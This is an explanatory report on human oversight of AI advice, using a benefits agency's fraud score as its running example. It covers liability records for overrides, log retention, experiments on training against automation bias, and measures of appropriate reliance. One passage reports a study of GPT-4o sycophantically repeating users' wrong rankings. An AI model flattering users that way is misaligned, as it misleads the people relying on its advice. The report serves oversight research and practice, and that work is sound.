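Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later experiment on the radiologist's way of working, which again used a missed brain bleed. Nearly 300 mock jurors were randomly divided into two groups. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. AJMC (2026) cautions that the result can't predict real verdicts and may not hold when the AI misses the abnormality. A dated note of the user's own view might also convince a jury that she thought for herself, but this experiment didn't test that.

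The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline US physicians. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) already advises physicians who depart from an AI's recommendation to document why, and to be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. The reason should generally be that following the recommendation would not have met the standard of care. Physicians who follow the AI should also be prepared to give a rationale, and following it without one may fall below that standard even if the patient does well.

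The FSMB expects physicians to have a reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI, but it explicitly asks for a written one only when they disagree. It also wants them to document how they used the output, though a note such as "AI result reviewed" might be enough for that. The guidance isn't binding (JD Supra), and the FSMB has set up a workgroup to draft further recommendations or model guidelines (FSMB, 2026).

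The FSMB expects physicians to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how an algorithm reached its output, even when the algorithm is too complex for people to understand. This seems hard to comply with, and it encourages guessing. Our caseworker doesn't know how the score combined its inputs, so it is more useful for her to record which input was wrong than to guess at an explanation.

### What automatic logs contain

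Article 26 will require deployers to keep the automatic logs that they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A log can supply the version, inputs, output and times, so the caseworker doesn't have to type them, but she has to enter her reason herself.

A log can give the wrong impression of what the user decided. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert then prescribed the same drug again, so the researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. The written record can also be wrong, and the log can expose this, for instance if the caseworker writes that she compared the payslips but the log shows that nobody opened them.

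Keeping logs for six months may not be enough for a benefits agency. If a claimant appeals after eight months and the log is gone, the agency can no longer show what the recommendation was or which wages it was based on. The agency should keep the log for at least as long as a claimant can appeal, if data protection law allows that. It also has to be able to find the log. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, writes from his consulting work that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

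### A training objective

The best judge of a record is someone who has to use it without having seen the case:

The caseworker receives six flagged claims with complete files, and a form on which the software has filled in the version, inputs, recommendation and times. After deciding each claim, she has two minutes to complete its record. A colleague who has not seen the claims then receives the records and the files. For at least five of the six claims, he can state the score's recommendation, her decision and her reasons from the record alone, and can find the document she based her decision on in the file within a minute. No record mentions a check she did not make. Two of the claims contain the same faulty input, and she reports it to the person responsible for the score.

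The figures are invented. At least two of the files should justify stopping the payment, so that the test covers reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing. The trainer should mark the record separately from the decision, because a reviewer can find the mistake in a wrong decision from a clear record but not from one that reads "Other".

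## Whether training produces these skills

A benefits agency that wants its caseworkers to catch wrong flags can tell them how such scores go wrong, let them experience some errors, teach them where this particular score fails, or have them practise on old claims and find out how they did. It can also have the software show prompts when caseworkers decide. Researchers have tested all of these methods, mostly in short experiments, and each seems to reduce some errors but not others.

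To measure a course's effect, researchers have to compare people who took it with similar people who didn't. They also have to give both groups a mix of correct and wrong advice, so that a habit of rejecting everything doesn't count as skill. Three recent trials with physicians lack a similar untrained group, although they look like tests of AI training.

### Three trials in Lahore

Researchers led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan ran all three trials, and every participating physician had already taken a course on language models. In the first two trials, the course lasted 20 hours and covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. For the third, the researchers required at least ten hours. The physicians then diagnosed up to six written cases, and reviewers scored their diagnoses, the evidence they gave and the next steps they proposed.

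| Trained physicians | One group received | The other group received | Adjusted difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | GPT-4o and the usual reference sources | The usual sources only | 27.5 points higher with GPT-4o |
| 44 | GPT-4o's advice, with planted errors in three of six cases | The same advice without planted errors | 14.0 points lower with the errors |
| 72 | ChatGPT-5.1's advice, with planted errors in three of six cases, and cues about its accuracy | The same advice without the cues | 7.6 points higher with the cues |

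None of the trials has an untrained group, so none of them measures the effect of training.

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. This difference shows the benefit of having the model, not of the training. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, according to the university, LUMS. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed.

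Access to GPT-4 added only 2 points in *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, an American trial that gave its 50 physicians no such course. But these physicians scored 74% without the model, so they had much less room to improve than the physicians in Lahore. The trials also used different models. Either difference could explain the smaller gain even if the course had no effect.

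The trial with 44 physicians, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, is more relevant to catching errors. GPT-4o's advice contained errors for one group, and physicians could choose whether to open it. About 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. The group whose advice contained errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. The trial was small, but the adjusted difference in average scores was 14 points, well above the 8 points it was designed to detect, according to its registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025).

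The average also understates the harm, because only half the cases contained errors. If both groups scored the same on the other half, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that had them. Wrong advice clearly still affected these physicians after the course. The course may have helped them anyway, since nobody knows whether untrained physicians would have lost 14 points or 30 on average across all cases.

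In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician might follow a mistaken letter from a specialist just as readily. The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a person or a textbook. *Human-AI dyads need new evaluation models*, a summary of a 2026 article by Rodman and Zwaan, gives their wider view that researchers should ask whether a physician and an AI together reason better than a physician alone.

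The objection matters little to a patient with the wrong diagnosis, but it affects what a course should teach. If people believe wrong information from any source, the course should spend less time on how language models work and more on checking claims against the evidence.

The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested two on-screen cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and the other was a traffic light for the individual case. According to the registered design from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models rated their confidence in the advice. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if all three were completely confident.

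The gain of 7.6 points could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light gave physicians information about which advice was wrong, so they could have improved by distrusting anything marked red, without getting better at judging advice themselves. The light may also work less well in ordinary use, because the researchers had planted the errors and one of the three models was GPT-5.1 itself, which could well be better at detecting planted errors than its own.

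### Telling people about errors

Warnings are the simplest kind of training. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues taught students about automation bias before a simulated flight task. They made fewer commission errors than untrained students, but no fewer omission errors. Warned caseworkers might therefore stop fewer honest people's payments but still miss fraud in claims the system didn't flag.

Mosier and colleagues tried similar training with professional airline crews in 2001 and found no effect. Results like this help explain why Parasuraman and Manzey were pessimistic about training in their 2010 review.

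Experiments with language models have also had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high school students eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Nineteen students first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The others read only a short general introduction.

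| | Read about ChatGPT's limits | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in accepting wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The increase in rejecting correct answers probably isn't, though with a sample of 36 the size of that increase is uncertain. Overall, the students who read the longer text responded appropriately to 57% of the answers, compared with 63% for the others. The longer text seems to have made students more suspicious in general without helping them find the errors.

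A general warning is most likely to backfire with a system that is usually right. If ChatGPT had been right nine times out of ten and the students had behaved the same way, those who read the longer text would have responded appropriately 62% of the time, and the others 77%. With our fraud flags, only about 30% of which are right, both groups would have responded appropriately about 55% of the time.

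Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with better results. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that a short text warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin's text may have worked better because it named a condition readers could look for, whereas a general list of ChatGPT's weaknesses doesn't help much with a particular maths puzzle.

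More detailed advice about one weakness doesn't necessarily help either. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied language models' tendency to agree with their users. Sixty adults ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then made a final choice. All watched a video about AI that covered this tendency. Then 28 learned general rules for writing clear instructions, while 32 learned to leave out their own assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence.

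After the specialised lesson, GPT-4o was less likely to put a participant's wrong items in exactly the same positions. But it repeated just as many of the wrong items, and the participants' final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. Because everyone had some training, the experiment doesn't show what either course achieves compared with no training.

A course can also make people feel more competent without making them better at the task. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults who played the part of a language model being trained rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points, compared with 51.4 in a control group. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. MIT News reported in June 2026 that, in an experiment on using AI to judge news, about a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at detection while their performance declined. An agency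 will therefore learn little about caseworkers' skills by asking them at the end of a course whether they feel better prepared.

### Letting people experience errors

People may take a system's fallibility more seriously once they have seen it fail. In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used a simulated process-control task in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. Some participants saw the aid fail on rare occasions during training. They later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the other participants did, but still not completely. The experiment was too small to establish that they were also less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

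People may also adapt to an AI's failures while they work. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), performance fell sharply when researchers reduced the quality of an AI's advice partway through a task, then partly recovered. Misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0% among non-experts on an art task, and from 51.0% to 43.9% among dermatology professionals.

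However, the art participants who did best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct (a correlation of about −0.42). Some of them may have resisted wrong advice because they resisted most advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, also describes clinicians' trust in an AI falling sharply after they saw it make errors, even though its performance still met reasonable expectations.

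An agency that uses this method should therefore mix wrong flags with correct ones. If the caseworker sees 20 wrong flags in a row, she may conclude that the score is useless. If six of the 20 are correct, which is close to the proportion at work, she still experiences the errors but has a reason to keep looking at flags.

### Teaching where a given system fails

A course can also teach people which cases a particular system gets wrong. This method best fits the caseworker's need to recognise claims outside the score's intended purpose, and there is some evidence that it works.

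In 2022, Chiang and Yin compared several tutorials for laypeople who made decisions with a machine-learning model. An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task, in cases where they could outperform the model. None of the tutorials changed how much the less able participants relied on the model. This makes sense because someone who can't judge a case independently has little to fall back on, even if they know the model may be wrong.

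Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) chose examples to show participants where an AI answered questions well and where it did badly. Participants tried to infer general rules from the examples. Those who inferred the right rules improved, but not everybody inferred them, which suggests that an agency should tell its caseworkers the rules as well as show them examples.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar et al., 2023) describes software that searched for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group in words, and participants learned these descriptions before they started work.

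On a task with images of roads, people and the AI were each right about 79% of the time when working alone, but untrained people using the AI were right only 77.2% of the time. The training raised accuracy by 5.4%. A comparison version without the groups of cases found by the software did not produce a significant gain, so familiarity with the task doesn't seem to explain the result. The training did not improve accuracy on a test of general knowledge. The researchers believe this is because the AI was about 20 points better than people at the test and gave explanations.

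In another 2023 experiment, Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people short descriptions of how an AI behaved on fake reviews, satellite images and pictures of birds. The descriptions helped people find more of the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate, while general warnings rarely achieve both.

For the fraud score, such a description could be "Often wrong for self-employed people, because the wage record does not include their income." The caseworker can check whether a claimant is self-employed and, if so, use the other evidence she has. But the agency has to discover the weakness first, and it will probably learn of some weaknesses only from override records.

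### Practice with feedback

Practice teaches people little about judging advice if they never find out which advice was wrong. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then a case to diagnose before and after consulting a chatbot. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate after consulting it and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. They noticed that it had affected them, but apparently not whether it had helped. The researchers recommend discussing the case with a teacher afterwards. Because all the students heard the lecture, the study can't show whether the lecture helped.

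*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared trained pupils with an untrained control group. The researchers tested 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15 on six science problems with access to a chatbot. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop, where they evaluated a chatbot's answers together and practised improving their questions to it. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot, but half the suggestions left out important information.

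| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor suggested question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good suggested question | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting a poor question | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Unlike the Estonian students, these pupils did not reject good material much more often. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. However, the improvement in their final scores was small. The school also assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. The test used weak answers to incomplete questions, and a plausible wrong answer to a good question might be harder to catch.

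Feedback can also come during the work. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an AI system warned clinicians about possible errors in their handling of a visit. Over time, they learned to make fewer common mistakes even before a warning appeared. But the finding doesn't show that they got better at noticing when the AI was wrong.

The best evidence for training people to interpret uncertainty comes from outside AI. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of political events. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared volunteers randomly assigned to a training module with others who received no training. The module took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events happen and to update their estimates as new information arrives.

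In each of the four years, the trained group's Brier scores were 6% to 11% better. A 10% improvement would lower a forecaster's score from 0.20 to 0.18. *ConfidenceBench* used the same measure for language models. Practice also helped, largely independently of the training. Forecasters could see their scores once the outcomes were known, whereas a caseworker who pays a flagged claim rarely finds out whether it was fraudulent.

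These are strong results for such a short course. But the volunteers estimated probabilities themselves rather than interpreting an AI's output, so the benefit for caseworkers might be much larger or smaller. The most useful habit for caseworkers to learn is probably starting from a base rate.

In 2001, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer tested training on problems closer to the caseworker's calculation. They used a computer tutorial to teach one group to solve probability problems by turning the figures into counts, and another to solve them by applying Bayes' rule. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems, but the group that learned with counts did better immediately and forgot less. Trainers should therefore teach caseworkers to convert percentages into counts, and make Bayes' rule optional.

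An agency can provide the feedback that ordinary work lacks by training caseworkers on closed claims from a random sample that investigators examined in full. The caseworker decides a claim, then immediately learns whether it was fraudulent and, if she was wrong, which document should have changed her mind.

### Prompts at the moment of decision

A prompt in the software can change users' decisions even if they have forgotten their training. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making users think before they accepted an AI's advice on replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some received it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation.

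They did not eliminate it, and participants liked the most effective designs least. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. An agency that introduces such a design should expect complaints, but these aren't evidence that the design is failing.

Other prompts mainly affect how often people accept advice. In 2024, Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer and two other changes to a language model's advice with 400 people. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who saw the richest display accepted more advice, both correct and wrong, than those who saw the plainest. They followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8%, but overrode only 35.4% of wrong advice, compared with 43.8%.

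Unlike these prompts, the Lahore traffic light could differ between correct and wrong advice. If every claim carries the same reminder to be careful, the caseworker can't use it to tell which claims need care. A more useful prompt would appear only when a claimant is self-employed or two wage entries are identical, and would name the document to check.

For ordinary claims, deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation is the design from Buçinca and colleagues that best fits the caseworker's work, and a full override record requires it anyway. But if the agency's new software drops the prompt to decide first, caseworkers who relied on it may be no better prepared than they were before they had it.

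### How long the skills last and whether they transfer

There is little evidence on how long the benefits of training last. Most of the experiments tested people in the same session as the training, and Clerc and colleagues waited only two days. The benefit of the forecasting training lasted through a tournament year, but the volunteers kept practising and seeing their scores throughout. We therefore can't infer much from it about a caseworker who takes a course in January and meets her first wrong flag in June.

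Transfer to a new system is even less certain, because none of these experiments trained people with one AI system and then tested them with another. The French workshop used exercises from outside science and still changed how pupils worked on science problems, but the pupils used a similar kind of chatbot throughout. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's participants transferred their skill to new problems of the same mathematical form.

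Lessons about one system's faults probably transfer worst. A caseworker who learns that the fraud score fails for self-employed people may distrust the next version's scores for them too, even if the provider has fixed the problem. The habits of opening the source document and starting from the base rate should last longer, because they don't depend on a particular system's faults.

None of the experiments covered here tested whether a course improves the records people keep when they override an AI, so the table leaves that skill out. The argument for teaching it is based on how the records are used.

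| Method | What improved | What did not improve, or got worse | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people about errors | Students made fewer commission errors; two short texts reduced over-reliance | Omission errors did not fall; one text made students reject more correct answers | Weak: results conflict, and airline crews showed no effect |
| Letting people experience errors | People checked the aid more thoroughly | Acceptance of wrong diagnoses did not clearly fall; trust can drop too far | Weak: the training experiment had 24 participants |
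| Teaching where a given system fails | Able users relied less on wrong advice; accuracy rose on road images | Less able users and general-knowledge answers did not improve | Moderate: several controlled experiments, but none in ordinary work |
| Practice with feedback | Forecasts became 6–11% more accurate; pupils questioned weak answers more often | Pupils' final scores rose only slightly | Strong for estimating probabilities, weak for catching an AI's errors |
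| Prompts at the moment of decision | Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice reduced over-reliance; accuracy cues raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points | Some over-reliance remained; some displays only made people accept more advice | Moderate while the prompt is present; no evidence of a lasting skill |

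## Testing whether a user is competent

An agency can easily record course attendance, quiz results and self-rated confidence, but these don't show whether a caseworker will catch a wrong flag. The physicians in Lahore had all completed a course, but planted errors still lowered their scores. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always accurate and would have passed a quiz on this, yet they mostly followed directives that the gauges contradicted. Self-ratings are no better as evidence, since people can report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them, as Raees and Papangelis point out.

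In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two ways to check whether human oversight meets Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor can go through a checklist, with items such as whether the person has received adequate training. Or researchers can observe the people overseeing a system for a set time and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them accurately. The checklist is cheap, but an auditor using it may approve oversight that doesn't work. Observation takes expertise and money, and its results may not apply to another workplace. The paper suggests combining them, for instance by adding observation when the checklist gives an unclear result. That seems too lenient for training, because "has received training" will almost always get a clear yes and so would rarely lead to observation.

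### What a performance test needs

The trainer has to know the right answer for every test case. The agency can use closed claims from the fully investigated random sample that it uses for practice, as long as the caseworker hasn't seen them. If those claims contain too few real errors, the agency can add some.

The test has to mix wrong and correct advice in an unpredictable order, so that rejecting everything doesn't earn full marks.

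The caseworker also has to enter her own decision before she sees the advice, as in most reliance experiments. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) supports this step on ethical grounds, because it matters whether the AI's advice led someone into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

### The measures

The simplest measures are the share of wrong advice that the user overrides, $h$, and the share of correct advice that she accepts, $1-f$:

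$$h = \frac{\text{wrong advice overridden}}{\text{all wrong advice}} \qquad\qquad 1-f = \frac{\text{correct advice accepted}}{\text{all correct advice}}$$

Schemmer and colleagues use two narrower measures, which count only cases where the user's first decision differed from the advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often the user keeps a correct first decision when the advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the user gives up a wrong first decision when the advice is correct.

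$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{first decision right, advice wrong, final decision right}}{\text{first decision right, advice wrong}}$$

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{first decision wrong, advice right, final decision right}}{\text{first decision wrong, advice right}}$$

Signal detection theory separates how well a user can tell wrong advice from correct advice and how readily she overrides advice in general. In this theory, each piece of advice looks more or less suspicious to her. Wrong advice looks more suspicious on average, but some correct advice looks suspicious too. Her sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average for wrong advice and the average for correct advice. Her criterion, $c$, is how suspicious advice must look before she overrides it.

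$$d' = z(h) - z(f) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(h) + z(f)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.8)$ is 0.84 and $z(0.2)$ is −0.84. A $d'$ of 0 means the user can't tell wrong advice from correct advice at all. A negative $c$ means she overrides advice readily, although some papers reverse the sign.

### Two trainees

Two hypothetical trainees, Nadia and Tom, each decided 40 claims before their course. The software's recommendations were correct on 20 of the claims and wrong on the other 20. After the course, they took a second test of the same size and difficulty. In both tests, each trainee's first decisions were right on 18 of the claims with wrong advice and 8 of the claims with correct advice, and neither trainee changed a first decision that the software agreed with. The course therefore changed only what they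 did when the software disagreed with them.

| Measure | Each before the course | Nadia after it | Tom after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden ($h$) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Correct advice accepted ($1-f$) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Right final decisions | 26 of 40 (65%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 10 of 18 (56%) | 16 of 18 (89%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
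| Relative AI reliance | 8 of 12 (67%) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 0.84 | 1.68 | 0.84 |
| Criterion ($c$) | 0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |

Nadia has learned to tell wrong advice from correct advice, while Tom has only become more suspicious. He catches as many errors as she does, so they would get the same mark on a test made up entirely of seeded errors. Relative self-reliance alone would not show the difference either, but the share of correct advice accepted, relative AI reliance and $d'$ all would.

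Accuracy also shows this here, but it depends on how much of the advice is wrong. If Tom treated the agency's 135 flagged claims as he treated the test, his accuracy would rise from 59% before the course to 71% after it, because most of the flags are wrong. With a system that is right 90% of the time, his accuracy would fall from 77% to 53%. His $d'$ would be 0.84 in all four cases. If the agency only wants its staff to follow fewer flags, it can raise the score's cut-off instead of paying for the course.

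*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) use signal detection theory to distinguish these two kinds of change. The overseers in *Beyond Accuracy* were language models.

The formula for $d'$ gives no finite value if a trainee catches every error, because $z(1)$ is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number of errors in the test. A trainee who catches 20 of 20 errors then gets a rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this remedy.

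Users often fail by ignoring correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* combines ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions in total. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their answer 80% of the time if they were right and the AI was wrong. On those figures, people ignored correct advice in about 14% of all decisions and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in less than 3%. An agency that tests only for over-reliance could miss most of its staff's avoidable errors.

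Using both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures can show where a change comes from. In their experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, relative AI reliance was 39%, compared with 30% without highlighting, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly differed (69% with highlighting, 72% without). Final accuracy alone (56% with, 54% without) would have shown no clear effect.

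Researchers haven't agreed on what to measure. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, ten relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and eight under-reliance. The review doesn't list any signal detection measures. Twenty of the experiments used lay people or crowd workers and seven used a simulated AI, so their scores are a poor benchmark for trained caseworkers.

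Over-reliance rates can also be calculated in different ways. Nadia accepts 4 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, which gives a rate of 20%. In the review's appendix, the rate is instead the number of right decisions that a user changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of initial disagreements. Nadia did this twice in 30 disagreements, so her rate would be 7%. An agency that buys a test should ask how the provider calculated the rate.

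Ibrahim and colleagues note that accept-or-reject measures don't work for language models, because a user can keep one sentence of an answer and correct the next. For AI-written summaries, the trainer can instead count how many wrong statements the caseworker corrects and how many correct ones she wrongly changes. Omissions need a separate count, since there is no statement to correct.

### How many cases are enough

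Suppose an agency requires caseworkers to catch 80% of wrong advice, and one of them catches 8 of 10 errors planted in a test. The 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 49% to 94%, so she might miss half of the errors at work even though she appears to have met the standard.

The interval comes from Wilson's formula, where $\hat{p}$ is the share she caught, $n$ is the number of seeded errors and $k$ is 1.96:

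$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{k^2}{2n} \pm k\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{k^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{k^2}{n}}$$

| Seeded errors | 95% interval if she catches 80% | Catches needed to put the whole interval above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | Impossible, even with 10 |
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 20 |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 46 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 88 |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 172 |

The trainer needs about four times as many cases to halve the width of the interval. At five minutes per case, a test with 100 seeded errors and 100 correct outputs would take almost 17 hours, which few agencies will pay for.

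A short test with a pass mark of 8 out of 10 would wrongly pass about one in six caseworkers whose true rate is 60% and wrongly fail about one in three whose true rate is 80%. Even with forty claims, the intervals for the share of correct advice accepted are wide, at 58% to 92% for Nadia and 30% to 70% for Tom, so the trainer should test both again before concluding that they differ.

The short tests in the earlier training objectives can still identify people who clearly need more practice, but they can't certify that someone meets an 80% standard. The agency can combine each caseworker's results from several sessions, as long as her skill doesn't change much between them. It can also measure a whole team. If 20 caseworkers each get ten seeded errors, the 200 results give a fairly precise average, though that average can be good even if a few people catch almost nothing.

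### Seeded errors in live work

A caseworker who knows she is taking a test will probably check more carefully than usual. Airports deal with this by testing baggage screeners while they work. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. After responding, the screener learns from a message that the threat was fictional and whether she caught it. This lets airports measure how well screeners detect objects that almost never turn up in real bags.

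*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI users. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately makes a system's advice worse to see whether people follow it when they would have done better alone. The organisation decides what kind of mistake to introduce, assesses the risk and runs the drill. Afterwards it checks whether the drill caused any harm and helps the people who relied on the AI too much, starting with a simple warning.

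In their example, doctors use an AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted medical error. The software stops any such email from going out. This is reasonably safe, but it reveals very little about each doctor. A doctor who sends 20 of these emails a day for 220 days a year would meet four or five planted errors a year, and would need over 11 years to meet 50. A hospital with 200 such doctors would get about 880 results a year, so drills at this rate are better for testing a hospital than an individual doctor.

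This kind of drill also tests only for over-reliance. Tom would do well in it, because nobody counts the correct drafts he rejects. The agency should also review a sample of responses to correct advice. Whether drills improve behaviour is unknown. Hunter and colleagues outline a randomised trial with at least 150 medical students but report no results.

The most serious hazard is that nobody catches the seeded error and it harms someone. If the agency puts a false wage entry in a real file, a caseworker might stop the claimant's payment or accuse her of fraud. The agency should use fictional claimants instead, and make sure the payment system and any automated agents can't act on their claims. Hunter and colleagues suggest letting doctors suspend drills when the risk is too high, and they rule out live drills in settings such as nuclear command.

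Users can also learn to recognise the test. If fictional claimants all have round incomes and no phone number, staff will soon spot them and tell their colleagues. The agency can check for this by comparing how many errors staff catch in new and reused cases. If caseworkers catch 90% of the errors in reused cases and 70% in new ones, only the second figure is evidence of their skill. Real errors from past override records are harder to recognise as tests than errors a trainer has invented. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may also make employees anxious about being tricked, or lead them to reject too much advice or switch to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor.

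Another problem is that errors are usually more common in a test than at work. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was right 86% of the time, but they chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The group's later work suggested that rarity mainly makes people less ready to report a target, while their ability to tell whether one is present stays much the same.

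A test in which errors are as rare as in real work can be impractically long. Only ten of the agency's 865 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so a caseworker would have to read about 87 of them for each fraud the system missed. The agency can use a high error rate in training to measure sensitivity, then plant a few errors in live work to see whether caseworkers still catch them when they are rare. It should tell caseworkers afterwards how often the real system is wrong, or they may expect errors as often as in the test.

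### Scoring an override record

Two markers who don't know how the claim turned out can score each record separately, with one point for each "yes":

1. Does the record show what the score recommended and what the caseworker decided?
2. Does it name a specific fact, other than the flag, as the reason?
3. Is that fact in the file, in the place the record gives?
4. Would the fact justify the decision under the agency's threshold?
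5. If the fact suggests a fault in the system, did she report it?

A record that reveals no fault automatically gets the point for question 5. The full record about the doubled wages gets five points. The poor record, with "Checked file" as its evidence and "Other" as its reason, gets one point for the recommendation and decision. It gets none for question 5 because the caseworker should have reported the duplicate entry. Any record that lists a check nobody made should get zero, however good the rest is.

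If the markers often disagree, the agency should rewrite the questions before it uses the scores. It should keep these scores separate from the measures of reliance, because Tom could make bad decisions and still write excellent records of them.

### When to test again

Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat tests of oversight, but mention system updates and staff changes as possible reasons to retest. Research on training doesn't give an interval either.

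The agency can decide what to retest by looking at what has changed. A new version of the score may have different weaknesses, so caseworkers need new cases that cover them. If the agency starts using the score for a benefit where only 1% of claims are fraudulent, caseworkers need to work out again how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent. A caseworker who returns after six months away should take the whole test, because both her skills and the system may have changed. Six months is a guess, and the agency could set the interval from evidence by retesting randomly chosen groups after three, six and twelve months and looking for a drop in $d'$.

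### Override rates and review times

Software can report how often each caseworker overrides the AI's score and how long she spends on a claim. Managers may be tempted to use these figures as test scores because they cost nothing to collect.

A caseworker who overrode 95 of the 135 flags at random would have the same override rate as one who decided every claim correctly, but would get only about 58% of the decisions right. Override rates can also differ because caseworkers handle different claims. A caseworker who mostly sees self-employed people, for whom the score doesn't work, should override more flags than her colleagues.

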